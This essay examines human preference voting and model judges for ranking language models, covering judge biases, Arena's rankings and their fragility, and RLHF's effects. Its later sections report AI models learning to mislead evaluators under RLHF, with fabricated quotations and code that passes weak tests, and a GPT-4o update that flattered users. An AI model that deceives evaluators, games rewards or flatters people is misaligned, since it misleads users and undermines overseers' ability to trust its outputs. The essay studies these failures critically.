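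Researchers usually correct for this by using a judge from another model family, but that may not be enough. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, shows that judges also favour related "student" models, such as those trained on text the judge wrote. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, instead try to disguise who wrote an answer, and warn that strong judges can recognise their own work even without a label. Researchers can avoid the problem when they compare two versions of a system built on the same model, because any favouritism applies equally to both.

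### Does direct comparison make judges more superficial?

Preference votes rest on the assumption that comparing two answers is easier than scoring each one. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that surface features can influence model judges more when they compare answers. They had each judge either choose between two answers or score each answer alone, with the higher score winning. They used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers and 319 trick pairs, in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

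On the trick pairs, every judge did worse when it compared the answers directly:

| Correct verdicts on trick pairs | Scored singly | Compared directly | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a comparison draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare. An interviewer choosing between two engineers might pick the more fluent speaker and overlook the other's stronger technical skills, but would probably think harder about technical skills when assessing each candidate alone. The judges' explanations give this some support. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway.

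In PRePair, the judge assesses each answer without seeing the other, then sees both answers with both assessments and chooses. Suppose the request is for the derivative of 2x² + 5x, and one answer is a friendly sentence giving 2x + 5 while the other is just "4x + 5". Assessing the friendly answer separately should reveal that it is wrong. In a control version, the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. This helped much less for most models, so the separation does seem to matter.

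The paper reports an average relative improvement of 24% over direct comparison, or about 11 percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from the weaker models. PRePair did slightly worse than plain single scoring with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o already had little trouble with direct comparison. Current judges may therefore hardly have this problem on pairs like these.

Scoring answers one at a time isn't better in general. On the ordinary answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when it compared two answers and 52.3% when it scored each one separately. Ties may explain some of that gap, since two scores on a short scale are often equal. Jeong and colleagues took their explanation from research on human decisions, so side-by-side voting might mislead people in the same way, but they tested only models.

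### A judge that tries the website first

A judge that only reads is also at a disadvantage when the answer is a working website, because the human voter has clicked around in it. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, gave the judge a record of an AI agent using the site. The agent looked at a screenshot, chose an action such as clicking a button or typing in a box, looked at the result and continued for up to 30 steps.

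The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, tested this on 6,858 comparisons from Arena's coding site. They kept only votes that named a winner and came from people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. Each judge assessed every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Flash:

| What the judge received | Agreement with human votes |
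|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot of the landing page | 67.6% |
| Code, the screenshot and a record of use | 69.1% |

Gemini agreed with about 240 more votes when it tried out the sites than when it only read the code, and more than half of that gain came from a single screenshot. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't measurably improve. A reward model that was trained on 20,160 earlier votes and also had the records did slightly better than Gemini (the paper gives both 70.2% and 70.8%). Liu and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 85.3%, for WebCraftBench, but annotators had corrected those votes first.

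A second test is more informative about helpfulness because it measures whether judges can tell if something works. Chi and colleagues drew 412 requirements from users' complaints about games built with AI, for example that the player can stand on a platform, and had a person verify which ones the games met. A judge that could only read the code recognised 63.0% of the unmet requirements, and one that could play the game recognised 71.1%. The two judges were nearly equal on met requirements, at 91.0% and 92.1%. The paper's overall accuracies, 77.0% and 81.6%, weight met and unmet requirements equally, although 323 of the 412 were unmet.

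This extra information also helped agents fix the games. An agent that played the games to test its repairs fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that only reread its code. A stronger model decided which repairs had succeeded, so these two figures depend on another model judge.

### Predicting Arena's ranking

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them. It uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena says this model is 8–10% more accurate at predicting votes than prompted judges such as GPT-5. To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and pairs of answers from the site and replaces one answer in each pair with the new model's. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the gap into a fractional vote, so a lead of 0.5 counts as 62% of a win.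 Arena then adds these votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. The whole process takes less than an hour.

Arena tested AutoEval fairly by training its reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval's scores correctly ranked two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. This is good evidence that AutoEval can predict how Arena's voters will rank new models, at least those released within a few months of the training data.

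The reward model can rank models correctly even if it often misjudges individual answers, because errors average out over many votes. Suppose one model wins 53% of human votes against another, and a judge reproduces each vote correctly only 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. The better model will win 0.53 × 0.7 + 0.47 × 0.3 ≈ 51% of the judge's votes. Its lead is smaller, but with enough votes the order will still be right. Other model judges also produce rankings close to human ones. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) reports up to 97% correlation with human judgements across 66 models.

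Model votes don't make first place much more secure either. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader of one Arena ranking by removing two of 57,477 human votes. In a version with model judges, they had to remove nine of 49,938 votes.

Even a perfect correlation between Arena's rankings and the reward model's wouldn't show that the higher-ranked models help people more. If Arena's voters favour a confident tone and the reward model has learned to score it highly, the two rankings will agree partly for that reason. The correlation could also weaken if developers train their models to score well on similar reward models.

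### What a judge can know that a voter doesn't

A reward model has an advantage over a single voter because it pools many people's choices, so one person's slip or unusual taste has little effect on it. But pooling doesn't remove mistakes that most voters share, and in Planorama most of the reward models were barely better than guessing at picking the plan that helped. So AutoEval makes preference voting much faster and cheaper, but it still measures preference.

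A prompted judge can use facts that voters don't know. For example, a judge with the correct number of electors, 538, can reject the fluent but wrong answer about American elections. GPT-4-Turbo did penalise severe errors more heavily than Arena's visitors. But the usual test would count the judge's verdict as a mistake whenever voters had chosen the wrong answer, so researchers must check the fact itself to credit the judge.

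Judges that run a program or play a game go further, because they can test something that neither answer states, such as whether a button works. Model judges add most to human votes when they run these tests, which suit software particularly well because an agent can use it much as a person would. An agent still can't show whether a person would find the button, and it has nothing to run when the answer is advice about a tap or a difficult colleague.

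## Does the ranking depend on who votes, on what and when?

A reward model that predicts Arena's votes well will also reproduce whatever is unusual about Arena's voters. Other people with other questions might rank the same models differently.

### How a different mix of voters can reverse a result

Suppose 80% of a site's voters are under 35. These voters choose model X over model Y 60% of the time, while older voters choose X 40% of the time. X wins with 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the votes. In a population where only 30% of people are under 35, X would lose with 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% of the votes, even if each age group chose X at the same rate as before.

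Pollsters use this calculation, known as reweighting, to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. If a share $w$ of people belong to a group that chooses X with probability $a$, and everyone else chooses X with probability $b$, then X's overall share is

$$wa + (1 - w)b$$

Here X wins as long as under-35s make up more than half of the population. If older voters had chosen X 52% of the time, X would win whatever the mix of ages. So a skewed set of voters can reverse the result between two models only if the groups disagree about which model is better. The same calculation applies to prompts. A model that wins 60% of coding requests and 40% of requests for household advice will lead on a site where most requests are about coding and trail on one where most are about household advice.

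Reweighting votes works only if the site records the relevant trait and its voters resemble the rest of their group. Pensioners who compare AI models for fun may have more in common with younger voters than with other pensioners. If so, giving their votes extra weight wouldn't show what other pensioners want.

### A ranking weighted to the census

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built HUMAINE, a ranking of this kind that covers 28 models. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns and typically six. Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on each of four qualities and overall.

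The researchers gave each model a general score $\theta$, plus an adjustment for every age group, ethnic group and political group. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its size in census data:

$$\text{population score} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\bar{u}_{\text{age}} + \bar{u}_{\text{ethnicity}} + \bar{u}_{\text{politics}}\right)$$

Each $\bar{u}$ is a weighted average, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three combined on the same scale as one. The method pulls adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support them, so a few odd votes can't move a model far. It also assumes that effects add up, for example that being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whichever party they support.

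Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models by this measure. The ranks of other models depended more on who voted. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

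Ranks exaggerate these differences, because many models below the top two had nearly equal scores and small changes could reorder them. Some of the 2.8-place movement must therefore be due to chance. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the rankings by age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and the extra movement across age groups is probably real.

A model's rank also depended on the quality being judged. xAI's Grok-3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly the conversation went, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Using the same votes, someone who wants a correct answer could reasonably choose a different model from someone who wants a pleasant conversation.

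People found some of these qualities much harder to compare than others:

| What people compared | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

In the youngest group, 32% of comparisons were ties on task performance but only 9.7% were ties overall. So in at least 22% of comparisons, people chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in how well the models did the task. Something else, most likely communication, decided those votes, so an overall vote can't be read as a vote on task performance. These choices may still have been sensible. GPT-4.1 later rated 92.6% of the conversations as having achieved their purpose, and if both models have done the job, a clearer or friendlier manner is a good reason to prefer one.

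The high share of ties on trust is probably due to the kind of conversations people had. Most people asked for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and a short chat about football gives a model few chances to behave unethically.

All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants for this study. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that anonymous volunteers aren't enough. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the analysis. They didn't reweight Arena's own votes, however, so HUMAINE doesn't show how far Arena's ranking would change if its voters were more representative of the public. HUMAINE's participants had also chosen to do paid online studies, and census weights can't correct for that.

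### Who votes on Arena, and about what

Researchers can't reweight Arena's older votes by voters' ages, because the public log doesn't include them. The log, which Chen and colleagues used, identifies voters only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. People who share an office connection may therefore count as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work may count as two. Nearly 1.8 million votes came from 491,867 of these codes, an average of fewer than four each, but the most active 1% accounted for 22% of the votes on models that hadn't changed. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an earlier Arena dataset, where only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times.

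Of the 1.26 million votes on unchanged models, 57% concerned prompts in English and 86% followed a single question and answer. A vote after one reply can't show how well a model would handle a follow-up question, which someone repairing a tap, for example, would probably have once the handle was off.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes the French voting site's ranking as indicative, because the result depends on the prompts, the users and their decision to take part.

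Scale AI's SEAL Showdown collects votes from people during ordinary chats. On one undated copy of its leaderboard, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shares first place with Gemini 3 Flash, while the version set to medium reasoning is 11th. For GPT-5, the chat version is 8th and the medium version 24th. People in everyday conversation may not need the extra reasoning. But the leaderboard gives only ranks and vote counts, so it can't show whether any difference from Arena's ranking comes from the voters, their questions or the date.

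### Which models the site shows, and how often

The site also influences the results, because it decides which models to compare. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena contests and 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

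A developer can gain from this through luck alone. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is quite ordinary. A margin of that size corresponds to a standard error of about 10 points, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of several identical copies will on average beat the true score by this much:

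| Identical copies tested | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

This gain would disappear if Arena discarded the test votes and scored the released model only on new ones. A developer can also gain by testing versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. If voters truly prefer the second version, it will keep its lead after release, and its score will correctly measure their preferences. But the developer has chosen a model to suit Arena's voters, and rivals that entered only one version haven't had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

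Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for those from the small company Reka. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Appearing more often doesn't in itself raise a model's score, because the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for how many contests each model has had and against whom. The advantage is that developers get more data for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, an automatic test that resembles Arena, while one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

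The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. Retiring old models is reasonable, but their scores are then based on old contests. The ranking can still compare a retired model A with a new model C if both have been matched against a model B. But if A faced B mostly on riddles and B faced C mostly on computer code, those results give little evidence of how A and C would compare on either.

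Arena's stated policy was more even-handed than these figures suggest. In December 2024 it committed to a consistent sampling rate across models, and said it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer or better alternatives met certain conditions. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena didn't follow this policy. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began the study because they thought the site was showing their model too rarely. Their evidence that private testing took place is strong, but they didn't have the scores of other companies' private versions, so they couldn't measure how much the testing had changed the public ranking.

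### Two votes out of 57,477

The ranking can also change when the voters, prompts and models all stay the same. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed Arena's leader by removing two votes. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

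The most influential votes tend to be upsets. The Bradley–Terry method sets scores so that each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If a model leads its opponent by 400 points, its predicted result is 0.91 of a win. A win differs from that by 0.09 and a loss by 0.91, so a loss affects the score about ten times as much. When Huang and colleagues removed two votes, the two leading GPT-4 versions swapped places. In each of those votes, one of the leaders had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

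A rough calculation shows how close the leaders must have been. Suppose a model has taken part in 5,000 contests and wins about 70% of them. Removing two such upsets would raise its score by about

$$174 \times \frac{2 \times 0.91}{5000 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

A model that leads another by 0.3 points should win 50.04% of their contests, so their order makes no difference to someone choosing an assistant.

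Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal was most likely to change the leader. When they instead removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games changed the top team. This shows that the two best teams were very close, not that basketball results are meaningless.

Ranks that allow for margins of error are more robust, but Huang and colleagues still had to remove only 29 votes to change which models shared first place. The most robust ranking was MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Its leader changed only after they removed 92 of 3,355 votes. They suggest that the experts and the questions explain this robustness. They also found that models with similar scores are easier to swap, so MT-bench may have been more robust partly because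 its six models had scores that were further apart.

The fragility matters mainly when people treat first place as an achievement in itself, for example in an advertisement or a purchasing decision. It gives little reason to doubt the order of models 100 points apart.

### Why one score per model fails for close relatives

A model's single score is meant to predict its results against every other model, including those it has rarely been compared with. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a systematic exception. Results against other models imply that Meta's Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of the same model, 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests that had a winner. On Arena's scale, the predicted rate corresponds to a gap of about 73 points and the actual rate to about 105.

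The researchers found the same pattern across 1.8 million Arena votes. They multiplied the gap between two models' scores by a number $k$ that depends on how closely the models are related:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s_A - s_B)}}$$

For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A higher value means that the better model wins more often than the scores suggest.

| Relationship | Estimated $k$ | What a predicted 60% becomes |
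|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 60.0% |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 61.2% |
| Same generation, different size | 1.26 | 62.5% |
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 63.5% |

One explanation is that related models answer in mostly the same way. If two answers about the tap both use six bold steps, the vote depends on the few things that differ, such as whether the answer mentions the stop tap. If one answer uses bold steps and the other uses plain paragraphs, the voter's taste in layout can outweigh the better instructions. Arena data from 2025 fit this explanation, since the similarity in wording between two models' answers predicted $k$ so well that knowing their family added almost nothing, though family still mattered in the 2024 data.

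Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all voters like bolded steps and half dislike them. Model A and its successor A+ both use bolded steps, and model B doesn't. Both groups choose A+ over A 60% of the time. Against B, A wins 80% of the votes from people who like bolded steps and 20% from the others, so 50% overall. A+ has 1.5 times A's odds with each group, so it wins 86% and 27%, or about 56% overall. The results against B therefore suggest that A+ would beat A only 56% of the time, not 60%, because averaging over voters with opposite tastes hides part of an improvement that both groups see.

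Bakshi and colleagues can't tell these two explanations apart. They cite related theoretical work, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), in which each voter has a fixed order of preference among the models. According to their summary, it shows that a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail a test of stability when voters' orders differ.

The effect was weaker in the 2025 votes, with multipliers of 1.24 for versions of the same model, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same company. That dataset was much smaller and each estimate is uncertain, but together they differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. The study is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

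Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The effect matters more to a company deciding whether to replace a model with a new version, since public scores will tend to understate how often people prefer the better version. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two versions gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. When they used votes against other models instead, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes they added.

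### How a stable ranking can hide falling satisfaction

All these results concern which model people prefer, not whether they are satisfied. Satisfaction can change while preferences stay stable. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the choice between the two answers stayed stable in 2024.

Their log doesn't contain the text of any prompt or answer, so they had to rule out other causes indirectly. The rise in "both are bad" votes was still 1.57 points a month after they allowed for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points on easy, single-question English prompts. Harder questions therefore didn't explain the rise, and neither did changes to Arena's website. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, "both are bad" became more likely by 2.30 points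 a month, though relatively few votes allow that comparison.

New voters were harsher too. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely, on their first recorded vote, to reject both answers from the same pair of models. This suggests that their expectations had risen before they came to the site, perhaps because they had used better assistants elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one contest didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so the change seems to have been gradual.

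The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties hardly changed. An invented example with roughly the same trend shows why the ranking didn't react. Out of every 100 votes on one pair of models:

| | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 48 | 38 |
| Weaker model wins | 24 | 19 |
| Tie | 18 | 18 |
| Both are bad | 10 | 25 |

In both January and August, the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner, which corresponds to a lead of 120 points. A ranking made from those votes would be the same in both months, although the share of people who found neither answer acceptable rose from 10% to 25%.

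A ranking can also count "both are bad" as a tie, with half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did when they calculated the models' strength. The stronger model would then score 62% in January and 59.5% in August, and its lead would shrink from about 85 to 67 points. The order would stay the same, but anyone looking only at the scores would think the weaker model was catching up, when people had actually become less satisfied with both.

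The evidence for a stable ranking is strongest for 2024. From January to mid-August, when the data end, the stronger model's share could have changed by at most about 2 points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months. The data can't show whether "both are bad" votes rose because voters wanted more from an answer or because they had become better at spotting its faults.

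Arena could measure satisfaction by asking after each contest which answer was better and whether either was good enough. To allow for rising standards, it could keep some old models in the contests and measure how much more harshly people judged them over time. Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction would show whether a model had improved, but Arena would also need to publish the uncorrected figure, because people who now expect more really are less satisfied with the same answer. Its votes from ordinary chats can't supply either figure, because they record only a choice between A and B.

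## What happens when a model is trained on what people prefer?

Votes that are good enough to rank models can still be poor training data, because training changes the answers a model gives, while ranking only compares existing ones. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so if a rare kind of answer wins votes without helping anyone, training will tend to make it common.

### How a good reward becomes a bad target

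If developers used RLHF to raise the reward model's scores and nothing else, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$$

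Here $\pi$ gives the trained model's probability of writing each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the starting model's, and $r$ is the reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards reward, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. The ideal solution takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward:

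$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but closely enough for the formula to show what goes wrong.

Suppose a starting model gives three kinds of answer to the question about the dripping tap:

| | Two sentences | Six steps | Ten padded paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
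| Share of the starting model's answers | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Readers who then fix the tap | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Voters mostly saw the two common kinds and rightly preferred the six steps, so the reward model learned that longer is better. As a way of ranking the starting model's answers, this works very well. If we draw two answers of different kinds at random, the more useful one has the higher reward about 95% of the time. But here is what happens as training pushes harder:

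| $\beta$ | Two sentences | Six steps | Padded | Average reward | Taps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.32 | 42% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 1.61 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 1.96 | 54% |
| 3 | 6% | 56% | 38% | 2.31 | 49% |
| 4 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 2.62 | 38% |

A little training helps because it replaces short answers with the six steps. With more training, padded answers replace those, and at $\beta = 4$ fewer people fix their taps than before training. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would think the model was steadily improving. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The penalty can prevent it, but the developer has to measure something other than the reward to find the right strength.

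The same thing can happen without training if an assistant drafts several answers and shows only the one with the highest reward. If 1% of drafts are padded, the chance that at least one is padded is 4% with four drafts and 63% with 100.

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the belief, training changes that share by

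$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the answers that agree, $m_0$ is the average among the rest, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Suppose voters choose an agreeable answer over a correction 60% of the time. That is a reward gap of about 0.41, assuming that all agreeable answers score the same and so do all corrections. A model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 66% of the time at $\beta = 5$. So a fairly mild bias in the votes can become a strong habit in the model. If the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, it will reach 7% at $\beta = 5$, because there are few agreeable answers to amplify.

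The average reward can be misleading. Corrections may score higher on average while a few agreeable answers score extremely well, and at high $\beta$ those few can outweigh the corrections. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that these differences in reward shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

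In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot. They used tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs.

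The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model trained on Arena votes and the other using a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the task's tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

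The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. All of the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Unlike Arena's visitors, they judged one answer at a time and said how confident they were that it was right.

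| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the change.

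The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one case, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3% but had a visible mistake.

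The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't getting lazy. But the time limit surely mattered. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test how more or less capable evaluators would do.

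### Was the training realistic?

This became one of the best-known pieces of evidence against RLHF, but the training had a serious flaw. While trying to build on the work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) noticed that their trained models chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found the cause in the code, which cut every passage off after a few hundred tokens and gave the reward models none of the passage at all. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, about 86–88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

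The model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version based on human preference votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only this setting because they lacked the computing power for more, and they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They found milder faults in the programming tasks. Roughly a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have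 encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers defending their set-up. They pointed out that popular training software also cuts text short, and argued that a reward model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to read a long article. The second point is reasonable, because people often vote on answers they can't check. But a company would be unlikely to train an assistant on questions while hiding the text it needs to answer them.

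Nobody has disputed that evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, so the figures for human judgement still count. The experiment shows that a model can learn to convince people without learning to be right. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, and the repaired version suggests that a model may well earn reward by being correct instead when it can.

### How a popular update made ChatGPT flatter people

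The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the company had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company published two accounts of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

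OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

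An invented example shows how a new signal can do this even when the old one is unchanged. Someone plans to quit their job tomorrow to sell candles. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

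With the second set of weights, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers the frank answer by as much as before.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
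| Expert testers who talked to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | There wasn't one |

The experts hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the positive results from users, and it later called its decision to go with the users "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

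The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence used in training. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, flattery will raise both the reward and the test result. Expert judgments of whether the model sounds wrong, and tests of whether it corrects false beliefs, are more useful checks because their results can differ from users' preferences.

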